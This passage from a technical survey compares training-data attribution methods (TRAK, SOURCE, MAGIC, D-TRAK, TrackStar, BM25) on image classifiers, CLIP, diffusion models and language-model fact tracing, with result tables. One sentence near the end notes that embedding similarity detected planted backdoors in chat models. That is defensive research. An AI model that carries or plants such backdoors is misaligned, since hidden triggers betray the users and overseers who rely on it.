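A more controlled comparison replaces TRAK's projected gradients with final-layer embeddings and keeps the rest of the method the same. Both versions average over 100 models.

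| Features in TRAK | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients of all layers | 0.516 | 0.413 | 0.589 |
| Final-layer embeddings | 0.198 | 0.120 | 0.195 |

This is strong evidence that the earlier layers contain information about counterfactual effects that the final embedding lacks. Park and colleagues describe the second version as equivalent to using only the last layer's gradients, but those gradients also contain a label signal, which a plain embedding does not. The missing label signal is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because an influence function restricted to the last layer does use the label and also reached only about 0.19 on QNLI.

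The parts of the TRAK formula differ greatly in importance. Park and colleagues changed them one at a time on CIFAR-2, using 2,000 projected dimensions:

| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK as designed | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| Averaging complete scores instead of their two parts | 0.416 |
| With the weights $r_j$ in the Hessian | 0.403 |
| Without the factor $1-p$ | 0.391 |
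| Without whitening | 0.056 |

Without whitening, the score is a tangent-kernel value multiplied by $1-p$, and it does no better than TracIn. Whitened final-layer embeddings reached 0.198 on the same dataset, so they predicted retraining much better than the whole network's tangent kernel did without whitening. Either gradients or embeddings can predict retraining better, depending on whether each method accounts for the rest of the training set.

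Two of the changes also show that the theory fits only loosely. The weights $r_j$ belong in the formula for logistic regression, but including them lowers the LDS. Averaging complete scores, the more natural way to combine models, also lowers it.

Averaging scores over several models improves TRAK a great deal. On CIFAR-2, TRAK with a single model has an LDS of 0.096. The scores must be computed from each model's own kernel before they are averaged. When Park and colleagues averaged the kernels first and computed one set of scores from the result, the LDS was only 0.120. This suggests that an ensemble of networks behaves more like many different kernel models than like one model with an average kernel.

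TRAK doesn't require fully trained models. Park and colleagues stopped training on CIFAR-10 after different numbers of epochs and computed TRAK scores from 100 models for each stopping point, using 1,000 projected dimensions.

| Epochs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.265 | 0.293 | 0.308 |

After 10 epochs, TRAK already has 86% of its final LDS. This agrees with Long's finding that most of the improvement in the tangent kernel comes early in training.

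Several checkpoints from one training run can also replace separately trained models. With 4,000 projected dimensions, 100 checkpoints gave an LDS of 0.355 when each came from a separate run, 0.350 when they came from 10 runs, and 0.329 when they came from 5 runs.

Park and colleagues compared the scores of individual training images with their datamodel weights. Across the training images with nonzero weights, the average rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models and 0.19 with 20. It was near zero for influence functions (0.03), TracIn (0.00) and random scores (−0.03). Even TRAK's ranking of individual images matches the datamodels' ranking only modestly, although sums of its scores over thousands of images predict the outputs of retrained models fairly well.

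TRAK is good enough to find training images that a prediction depends on. One test is to find a set of training images whose removal makes the retrained network misclassify a given photograph. TRAK scores computed from 100 models were about as effective for this as datamodels from 50,000 models.

### Removing captioned images from CLIP's training set

The clearest direct comparison of TRAK with embedding similarity uses CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. One network embeds images and another embeds captions. Training increases the cosine similarity of correct pairs and decreases that of incorrect pairs within the same batch.

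Park and colleagues trained such a model on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. To find which training pairs led the model to connect a particular image with its caption, they defined the output to explain as the sum of two log-odds, one for picking the right caption for the image and the other for picking the right image for the caption. This turns the task into two classification problems, so the usual TRAK formula applies.

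The baseline was the average of two cosine similarities in CLIP's own embedding space, one between the images and one between the captions. In one example, the nearest training pair by this measure showed a polar bear but had a negative TRAK score. Training on an image that looks like the target but has a different caption could plausibly move the target image's embedding away from that of its own caption, an effect that similarity alone can't detect.

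Another target showed giraffes, though its caption did not mention them. The training pairs that CLIP similarity ranked highest all showed giraffes. The pairs with the highest TRAK scores did not all show giraffes, but their captions contained the phrase "a couple of animals". Someone searching for similar pictures would prefer the CLIP results, but those captions seem more relevant to how the model learned to match this image with its caption.

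For each of 100 randomly chosen image–caption pairs from the validation set, Park and colleagues removed the training pairs with the highest scores, retrained from scratch ten times, and measured how much the cosine similarity between the target image and its caption fell.

| Method that chose the 400 removed pairs | Average fall in image–caption similarity |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space | 0.11 |
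| TracIn | no significant effect |

The 400 pairs are less than 0.5% of the training set. The TracIn result suggests that removing 400 pairs has little effect unless they are well chosen. Removing the pairs that TRAK selected had a much larger effect than removing the nearest neighbours, which is good evidence that resemblance and influence differ in practice.

This result is weaker evidence for the tangent kernel itself, because TRAK differs from the baseline in its whitening as well as in its features. TracIn also uses gradients but does not whiten them, and removing the pairs it chose had less effect than removing the nearest neighbours in embedding space. As on CIFAR-2, embeddings can do better than gradients that are not corrected for the rest of the data.

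### Following the training run

TRAK uses a trained network to estimate where a refitted model would end up. Unrolled differentiation instead works out what would have happened if a particular example had been missing from the actual training run, by following the effect of its absence through every later step.

Suppose training uses batches of $B$ examples, and example $i$ is in the batch at step $t$. Without it, the parameters after that step would differ by $(\eta_t/B)\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_t)$. The next step changes this difference. If the parameters differ by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient differs by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss, so one step of gradient descent turns $\delta$ into $(I-\eta H)\delta$. Multiplying these factors together until the end of training gives

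$$\Delta f\approx\sum_{t:\,i\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_T)^\top\Bigl[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Bigr]\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_t).$$

This is still an inner product of two gradients with a matrix between them, but it uses the training example's gradient from when the network learned from it, so an example that the network fitted long ago can still get credit. TracIn has the same advantage but leaves out the matrix, so it doesn't account for how later training steps change the effects of earlier ones.

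Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every step, which is usually too much to store. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced a cheaper approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps of size $\eta$ then multiplies an example's gradient by

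$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

and each later segment multiplies the result by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $K=100$, the numbers are:

| Curvature | Influence function, $1/\sigma$ | SOURCE, one segment | Share left after another segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.90 |

The two methods agree in the steep direction because 100 steps are enough to reach the minimum. The influence function's estimate is about ten times too large in the flat direction because it assumes that training continues to convergence. The last column shows that later training almost completely erases an early example's effect in steep directions but preserves most of it in flat ones.

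Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with TRAK, TracIn, influence functions and the similarity of final-layer embeddings. The tasks were regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. SOURCE used six checkpoints and three segments. When each method used one training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS. When each method averaged over ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

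SOURCE's advantage was clearest where a kernel taken at the end of training should work poorly. In one test, the networks trained for only three epochs on data with partly corrupted targets. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had outperformed in the earlier comparisons. In another test, the networks trained on one set of images and then on a second, and the task was to predict the effect of removing images from the first set. Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the two stages, whereas SOURCE assigns a segment to each. Even with a single model, SOURCE usually did better than the other methods did with ten.

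An example's influence can also depend on when it appears in training. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), Wang, Song and colleagues define trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence as the effect of removing an example from one particular step, with the order of all the other data unchanged. They estimate it by storing a vector for each training example that summarizes how later training modifies its effect, then taking the inner product of that vector with a test gradient. They found that examples from the beginning and end of training affected the final model more than those in the middle. A tangent kernel computed at the final parameters would give two identical examples the same score regardless of when they appeared.

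### Nearly exact predictions for one training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact first-order effect of each training example's weight on the trained network's output. A weight of 1 means that the example is in the training set, and 0 means that it isn't. MAGIC differentiates the output with respect to these weights through the whole training run. It works backwards from the last step, reloading or recomputing earlier states of the network as needed, and adds up each example's contribution. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the result a metagradient. One metagradient predicts how removing any subset of the training data would change one test output.

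With MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom also address a different problem from the LDS of Park and colleagues, which concerns the average output over random seeds. They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, then predict how that specific training run would have turned out with some examples missing. Without random variation between runs, perfect prediction is possible in principle.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the baselines (TRAK and an influence function) did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes almost exactly. The baselines' predictions were off by orders of magnitude, so the researchers had to rescale them to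 plot them on the same graph.

MAGIC's 0.96 and TRAK's 0.413 come from different tests, so they don't show that MAGIC is more than twice as accurate. The first figure is for removing 1% of the data from a known run, and the second is for removing half the data and averaging over seeds. MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data is removed, noticeably so at 20%, because a first-order approximation becomes less accurate further from the original training set. MAGIC also uses the exact order of the batches, which a method designed to predict average behaviour does not. Still, the baselines in Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments stayed below 0.4 in every setting, so much of the difference is probably real. To predict average behaviour, one could average MAGIC's scores over several seeds.

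The main drawback is that the computation required grows with the number of test examples. Explaining one CIFAR-10 output takes 3 to 5 times as long as training the network once, and is 20 to 100 times faster than using TRAK. Explaining 2,000 outputs, as in the usual LDS, would take as much computation as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs, while the computation for TRAK would barely change. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* aims to recover the metagradients for many test examples at once.

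MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight doesn't greatly change the result. Standard training often isn't smooth. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

*Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, independently tested MAGIC, SOURCE and an influence function. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and computed the LDS for 50 test passages. The scores were comparable to those in the original papers.

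### Image generators

Diffusion models, which power many image generators, learn to predict the noise in a noisy image. If $\epsilon$ is the real noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction, the training loss is $\lVert\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\rVert^2$. The natural way to adapt TRAK is to use the gradient of this loss. Zheng, Pang and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) that other choices gave a higher LDS, although no theory motivated them. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the gradient of $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, the squared size of the predicted noise, without comparing the prediction with the real noise.

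One possible explanation involves the residual. If $J$ is the derivative of the predicted noise with respect to the parameters, the two gradients are

$$2J^\top(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2J^\top\epsilon_\theta.$$

In a well-trained model, $\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon$ may be small and mostly random, while $\epsilon_\theta$ is not. The gradient computed from $\epsilon_\theta$ would then describe what the model has learned about the image more reliably. TRAK's output for classifiers avoids vanishing gradients for a similar reason. But this explanation came after the result, and it does not show that the same choice would work for other kinds of models. D-TRAK's result is a good reason to test attribution formulas by retraining instead of trusting their derivations.

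Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) compared influence with image resemblance in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. They changed a model's parameters to make it worse at producing an image it had generated, while trying to preserve unrelated abilities. They then ranked the training images by how much the model's loss on each had changed. For one small step of gradient ascent, this change would be proportional to the inner product of the loss gradients for the training image and the generated image. To test the ranking, they removed the top images and retrained the model from scratch. This impaired the model's ability to reproduce the generated image more than removing the training images with the most similar embeddings did.

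Those embeddings came from separate vision models, so the similarity scores would be the same for any generator trained on the same images. The scores can be used to find training images that look like the output, but they contain no information about what a particular generator learned from those images.

### How random seeds lower the LDS

An LDS below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the attribution scores are wrong. Five networks trained on the same subset give only a noisy estimate of the average output, and no method can predict the noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how much this matters. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. With $R$ networks per subset, the expected correlation is

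$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. The formula is for the ordinary Pearson correlation, but in their experiments the Spearman correlation differed from it by only about 0.02 at most.

They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on QNLI and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. With five networks per subset, even perfect attribution scores would therefore have an LDS of only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, but 0.98 on QNLI. If the networks of Park and colleagues were about as noisy, TRAK's 0.413 on CIFAR-10 would correspond to roughly 0.54 without noise, and its 0.589 on QNLI to 0.60. Most of the apparent difference between the two datasets would then come from seed noise. The noise lowers every method's LDS on a given test example by the same factor, so it shouldn't change which method is best.

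Using more subsets doesn't remove this error. Training more networks on each subset reduces it, as does estimating the noise and correcting for it. Vary and colleagues show that two networks per subset are enough for the correction. On CIFAR-10, the correction removed much of the error that remained after averaging 20 networks per subset. They also reproduced the standard five-network LDS with between a fifth and a half of the usual training runs.

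The attribution scores also have random errors, for example from the projection or the choice of trained model. This partly explains why averaging over models helps TRAK so much. Comparing a method that uses one model with a method that uses 100 may therefore mainly measure how much noise each has averaged out.

### Additive scores and random subsets

The LDS adds up individual scores, so it can't measure how well a method captures interactions between training examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Groups 1 and 2 could be interchangeable sets of pictures that train a model to recognize fur, and groups 3 and 4 could do the same for ears.

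By symmetry, all four groups should get the same score, say 0.25, so the predicted output for any two groups is 0.5. But the real output is 0 for groups 1 and 2 together, and 1 for groups 1 and 3. Even a method based on the exact rule would lose this information if it had to give each group a single score.

How serious this is depends on the output. Park and colleagues chose the log-odds of the correct class because earlier work had found that it responds nearly linearly to the training data. The loss responds much less linearly. An output that isn't close to linear limits the LDS of every additive method.

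Random subsets also rarely leave out a whole group of similar examples. If a photograph has ten near-duplicates in the training set, a random half leaves out all ten only about once in 1,000 draws. An LDS based on 100 subsets will probably never include that case, even though it may matter most for the photograph. Removing the top-ranked examples, as in the CLIP experiment, tests it directly. The two kinds of test can rank methods differently. SOURCE did not have the highest LDS on CIFAR-10 when the methods averaged over ten models, but it was the best at finding images whose removal made the network misclassify a photograph.

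Bae and colleagues removed only one training example at a time. The correlations of all methods dropped sharply, at least partly because such small effects are hard to separate from random variation. A high LDS on half-size subsets therefore does not guarantee that the scores of individual examples are accurate.

Most researchers cannot retrain a large language model hundreds of times. *LoRIF* (2026) instead recommends the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the target text rises after one gradient step on the training examples that a method ranks highest. Methods with a higher LDS also tended to have a higher tail-patch score, except for representation similarity. The test favours methods that compare gradients over those that compare embeddings, whether or not their choices would matter most after retraining, because a gradient step raises the target's probability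 most when the loss gradients of the training examples and the target align.

A method that predicts retrained outputs well may not be useful for other tasks. Bae and colleagues are unsure whether better counterfactual prediction helps with tasks such as finding mislabelled data or the source of a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) similarly warns that, because of randomness in training, agreement with retrained models doesn't guarantee better retrieval of the relevant documents.

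## Tests on facts learned by language models

An attribution method should be able to find the text from which a language model learned a particular fact. On the same data, plain word matching is better than TRAK at finding training texts that state a fact, but removing the texts TRAK picks harms the model's answers more. This is probably because the texts that support an answer are often not the ones that cause the model to give it. The original experiment was small, and TRAK's performance depends heavily on the details of its formula.

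### The FTRACE-TREx benchmark

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTRACE-TREx, the benchmark that most of this work uses. It is built from Wikipedia abstracts, the summaries at the top of articles. An existing dataset, TREx, annotates each abstract with the facts it states, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris", "capital of" and "France". Akyürek and colleagues hide the subject or object of a fact and train a model to fill the gap, which gives about 1.56 million training examples. Each of the 31,000 queries tests a single fact, for example "Mishal Husain works for ___". For each query, an attribution method should retrieve the training texts annotated with the same fact.

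One test used mT5-base, a language model with 580 million parameters. The queries were ones that the model failed before fine-tuning and got right afterwards, so the fine-tuning texts presumably taught it those facts. Computing gradients for every training example would have taken too long, so the methods ranked a smaller set of candidate texts for each query. Each set contained all the texts that state the fact, the 100 texts that best match the query's words, 100 with the same answer and 100 random ones.

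The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is one divided by the rank of the first correct text, averaged over the queries. If the first correct text is in 1st, 2nd and 10th place for three queries, the MRR is $(1+0.5+0.1)/3=0.53$. Only the first correct text counts, so a method can get a perfect score while ranking all the other correct texts last.

### Matching words with BM25

BM25 is a standard formula from search engines, and it never consults the language model. Apart from a term that is the same for every text, the version that Akyürek and colleagues used gives a training text $z$ the score

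$$\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\bigl(1-b+b\,L(z)/\bar L\bigr)+f(z,t)},$$

where the sum runs over the words $t$ of the query and $f(z,t)$ counts how often $t$ occurs in the text. $N$ is the number of texts, $N_t$ the number that contain the word, $L(z)$ the length of the text and $\bar L$ the average length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control the effects of repetition and length.

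The logarithm makes rare words count more. Among a million texts, a word found in ten has a weight of 11.5, and a word found in half has a weight of 0.7. The fraction limits how much repeating a word raises the score. In a text of average length with $k_1=1.5$, it is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two and never more than 2.5. The query includes the answer, so for "Mishal Husain works for BBC", a text's BM25 score depends mostly on whether it contains "Mishal", "Husain" and "BBC".

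Akyürek and colleagues compared it with a cosine-scaled version of TracIn and with the cosine similarity of the model's own embeddings. They also made a second benchmark from invented facts about numbered entities, and varied the wording so that "entity-4" in one text could be "IV-entity" in another. The table gives the MRR for both benchmarks.

| Method | Real facts, after fine-tuning | Real facts, before fine-tuning | Invented facts |
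|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| TracIn | 0.486 | 0.624 | 1.000 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.996 |
| Any text with the same answer | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

BM25 outperforms the other methods on real facts but falls behind them on invented ones, where the names no longer match reliably. Embeddings do about as well as gradients overall, but the embeddings tested were not taken from the last layer. Akyürek and colleagues chose the best layers for each method, and when they compared layers, both methods did best with the word-embedding layer, at the bottom of the network. They conclude that embedding similarity works here largely because it captures similar wording.

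Oddly, TracIn does better on real facts with checkpoints from before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned those facts. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the cause is saturation, meaning that once the model has learned a fact, the gradients on texts about it contain little signal.

### Removing the texts and retraining

Park and colleagues ran TRAK on the same benchmark with a smaller model, mT5-small (300 million parameters). A hidden phrase can have several tokens (words or pieces of words), so they defined the output to explain as the sum of the tokens' log-odds. TRAK's MRR was 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25.

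The 0.09 probably reflects a weak version of TracIn. It is lower than even the 0.145 that Akyürek and colleagues got by returning any text with the right answer, although they used a larger model, so the figures are hard to compare. In their tests, leaving out the cosine scaling alone could lower TracIn's MRR by 0.33.

By this measure, TRAK is far worse than BM25, a word search. Park and colleagues then tested whether the texts TRAK ranked highly affected the model's accuracy. They took 50 queries that the model answered correctly only after fine-tuning and collected the 500 top-ranked training examples for each. They removed all of these examples at once, fine-tuned the original mT5-small again, and measured accuracy on the 50 queries. They repeated the test by removing the examples BM25 ranked highest, and again by removing every training example annotated as stating one of the 50 facts.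 The results are averages over eight models.

| Removed from about 1.56 million training examples | Number removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 17,914 | 34% |
| Highest BM25 scores | 18,146 | 10% |
| All examples annotated with the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the model still answered 88% of the queries correctly after every annotated statement of the 50 facts was removed. The best matches were not the examples that the model depended on, as was also the case with the captioned images that Park and colleagues removed from CLIP's training set.

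### How a model can answer without the fact

Park and colleagues suggest three explanations, most of which Akyürek and colleagues had already raised. One is that the annotations contain errors. They are certainly loose. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", with the answer "piano", the benchmark accepts a sentence about a piece Leighton wrote for piano. For Mishal Husain, it accepts a sentence saying that she took over a role on a spelling show broadcast by the BBC. Both sentences contain the right names without quite stating the fact, which favors methods that match names.

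Missing annotations would matter more here, because unlabelled texts stating a fact could remain in the training data. But those texts would normally still contain the fact's subject and object, so BM25 should have found most of them, and removing the texts it selected lowered accuracy by only 10%. Park and colleagues also doubt that errors alone could explain such a large gap.

Another explanation is that the model combines facts. If a model has read that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, it can name the country with the largest pyramid. Neither sentence states that fact, so the benchmark would count both as wrong.

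The model may also learn from the form of a sentence. Park and colleagues give the example of a text saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. This text could help a model answer that a person from Korea is Korean, although it does not mention Korea.

The model's earlier training is another possible explanation. According to Akyürek and colleagues, the text used to pretrain mT5 included all of Wikipedia, so the model had probably been trained on many of these facts before fine-tuning. They warn that an answer could already have been "close to the surface" even if the model answered the query incorrectly. Fine-tuning may then have mainly taught it how to respond to this kind of query. In that case, part of the cause of its answers would be in the pretraining data, which a method that ranks only the fine-tuning texts does not search.

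All of these except annotation errors involve the difference between text that supports an answer and text that causes it. A text *supports* an answer if it states or implies it, whatever model is trained on the text. A text *causes* an answer if the model would answer differently without it. Park and colleagues call the search for supporting text fact tracing and the search for causes behavior tracing. Checking whether an answer is true requires supporting text, which a search engine can find. To explain why a particular model gave a wrong answer, one needs the causes, which can differ between two models trained on the same texts.

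### Whether 50 queries are enough

With fifty queries, TRAK's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If each query were one independent yes-or-no result, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points for the 34% and about 5 for the 12%. The 22-point difference would then be 2.7 standard errors, and averaging over eight models makes the estimates somewhat more precise than that. The difference between 10% and 12% is well within sampling error.

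The set removed using TRAK had two-thirds more examples than the set removed using the annotations. This difference is less of a concern because the BM25 set was slightly larger than TRAK's, and removing it had little effect.

It is less clear how the removed texts had helped the model. Park and colleagues removed the texts chosen for all 50 queries together and report accuracy only on those queries. If TRAK had picked texts that help the model fill gaps in general, accuracy would presumably have fallen on every other query too, and the texts would not be the source of these particular facts. Testing other queries would have settled this. Training without 18,000 random examples would also have shown how much of the 10% and 12% was ordinary variation between training runs.

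A later replication supports the general finding but not the version of TRAK that Park and colleagues published. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* removed top-ranked texts from FTRACE-TREx in the same way, with eight retraining seeds. When the most texts were removed, accuracy fell by only 8% with the published TRAK score, by 40% with a version that omits the factor $1-p$, and by 30% with the usual form of EK-FAC, an approximation of the influence function.

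The effect of $1-p$ makes sense for memorized facts. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct words for a gap in a training text, the factor reduces that text's score to a hundredth, even if the model learned the answer from that text. Yet the same factor had made TRAK better at predicting the outputs of retrained image classifiers, so the best formula for that task differed from the best one for finding the texts that a language model needs.

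More than one experiment backs the distinction between support and cause, but the 34% figure comes from only one. That figure shouldn't be treated as a typical effect, let alone as an estimate for large models trained from scratch.

### Searching the pretraining data of a larger model

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in pretraining in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then searched all of C4 for passages that influenced the models' answers to 5,415 factual queries.

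Their method, TrackStar, compares loss gradients after several corrections:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L_z}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

The vector $V$ contains a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which the optimizer already keeps during training. Dividing by the square root of $V$ stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating. $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 dimensions. Even after this projection, the stored gradients for C4 take up 87 TB.

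Multiplying each gradient by $R^{-1/2}$ whitens it, which puts half of the correction on each side of the inner product. With ordinary whitening, too many of the retrieved passages still merely resembled the queries' template, such as "is located in the following country:". Chang and colleagues therefore mixed the second-moment matrix of the training gradients with that of the query gradients, which reduces the weight of whatever all the queries have in common. The last step scales the inner product to a cosine.

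They couldn't retrain an 8-billion-parameter model without selected passages, so they measured causal effect with the tail-patch score, the rise in the right answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved text. They took a separate step on each of the top ten texts and averaged the results. They measured support with mean reciprocal rank (MRR). They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a separate text-embedding model. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, first when searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then when searching C4. Tail-patch scores are in percentage points.

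| Method | Wikipedia: MRR | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: MRR | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02 | – | – |
| Loss gradients, inner product | 0.064 | +0.35 | 0.003 | +0.04 |
| Loss gradients, cosine | 0.266 | +0.65 | 0.252 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |
| Sentences annotated with the fact | – | +0.52 | – | – |

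The pattern from mT5 appears again, with a hundred times as many queries. BM25 and Gecko find supporting text much more often than TrackStar does, but a training step on the examples TrackStar retrieves raises the probability of the answer more than twice as much as a step on theirs. It also raises that probability more than a step on sentences that state the fact.

Small candidate sets had greatly raised TRAK's earlier score. When Chang and colleagues ranked only a few hundred candidates per query, as Park and colleagues had, TRAK's MRR was 0.401, close to the original 0.42. When they ranked all 19.6 million sentences, which gave irrelevant ones far more chances to score highly, it was 0.001. They attribute this low score to the missing cosine scaling and, again, to the factor $1-p$, which TRAK averages over a whole text. Applying the factor to each token separately raised the MRR to 0.122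 in their tests.

Scaling to a cosine is the most valuable correction in the table. On C4 it raised the MRR from 0.003 to 0.252, because without it the search often returned long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. It also raised the tail-patch score, which is unexpected, since a larger gradient should have more effect in a single plain gradient step. Chang and colleagues think the scaling removes noise. Their optimizer, Adafactor, may also contribute, because it usually limits the size of an update and so reduces the advantage of a very large gradient.

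### Problems with measuring cause by one more step

The tail-patch score favours methods that compare loss gradients. It also measures how much a passage would help the finished model learn a fact now, which may differ from how much the passage helped during training. If the model has already learned a fact perfectly from a passage, one more training step on that passage would hardly change the model.

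Chang and colleagues report tail-patch scores separately for facts the model already answers correctly and facts it gets wrong, and their results suggest that this distinction matters.

| Texts (Wikipedia search) | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences annotated with the fact | +0.32 | +1.10 |
| BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 |
| TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 |

The texts TrackStar selects have 2.2 times the effect of sentences that state the fact when the model already knows the fact, but only 1.3 times when it doesn't. Much of the gap between support and cause in this test therefore comes from saturation, where the model has already learned the fact and a sentence stating it adds little. A smaller gap remains for unknown facts, and saturation can't explain the mT5 result, because Park and colleagues removed the texts before fine-tuning.

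The support measure can itself be wrong on C4. Nobody had annotated the passages, so Chang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each one supports the answer. A manual check found that the model had misjudged 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.

### What the influential passages contain

For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages out of 365 million supports the answer. Many of the other facts fit the explanations for the mT5 result. When the query asks what Disneyland is named after, the top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which is a clear example of learning from sentence form. For the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a model could infer that he spoke Dutch natively.

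Another type of passage helps the model guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. Such a passage could teach a model to connect the first name with Ethiopia, which is often enough to guess the capital. Such partial matches were more common for facts that appear rarely in C4. Some results were noise. For example, the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an announcement for a comedy podcast.

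TrackStar found supporting passages more often as the models grew and trained on more text. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that better models rely more on texts that state a fact. The random projection is unlikely to have produced the trend, because it probably hurts the largest model most. The smaller models' scores had nearly stopped improving at 65,536 dimensions, while the 8-billion-parameter model's scores were still improving. But even in the largest model, the passages that supported a fact differed greatly from those that most influenced the model's prediction.

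### Newer benchmarks with less shared wording

If BM25 wins because queries and texts share names, changing the wording should change the ranking of the methods. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, found that it does. In its test on facts, attribution methods consistently beat both BM25 and the similarity of the model's own representations, and the paper explains BM25's earlier wins by shared wording. In its retraining experiments, the model's factual answers changed most when the texts found by attribution methods were removed. *FASTTRACK* (2024) makes word matching harder in a different way, by adding pairs of passages from Wikipedia revisions that often share most of their words, although one supports a claim and the other contradicts it.

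*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* varies these conditions one at a time. It fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, and asks about them in a format that the texts stating the facts never use. BM25 still does well because the function names are unique. TRAK, one of the gradient methods, finds about 90% of the right texts when one text states each fact, but less than 10% when 50 do. Adding irrelevant texts in the format of the query brings TRAK's share close to zero.

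The paper attributes the problem to averaging scores over a whole text, since only a few tokens state the fact and the scores of the others outweigh theirs. In a test with 50 texts per fact and misleading texts added, plain inner products of loss gradients found 1% of the right texts. Using log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, and also averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. With real facts, choosing the top tokens affected the removal test much less than changing the loss did.

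Final-layer similarity did poorly throughout these experiments, though it had found planted backdoors in chat models almost every time. The backdoor texts shared wording with the test input, whereas here the query and the right texts share a fact but not a format. An embedding of the whole input may mostly encode what kind of text it is.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids storing a gradient for each training text. It slightly changes the model to make it better, and also worse, at producing a given output, and ranks training samples by how much their loss changes. The unlearning test on image generators ranked samples the same way but only made the model worse. The paper reports stronger results than BM25 and Gecko on factual text, judged by changes in the model's probabilities. It also includes a baseline of random training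 samples, which the original mT5 experiment lacked.

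## Tests by choosing training data for language models

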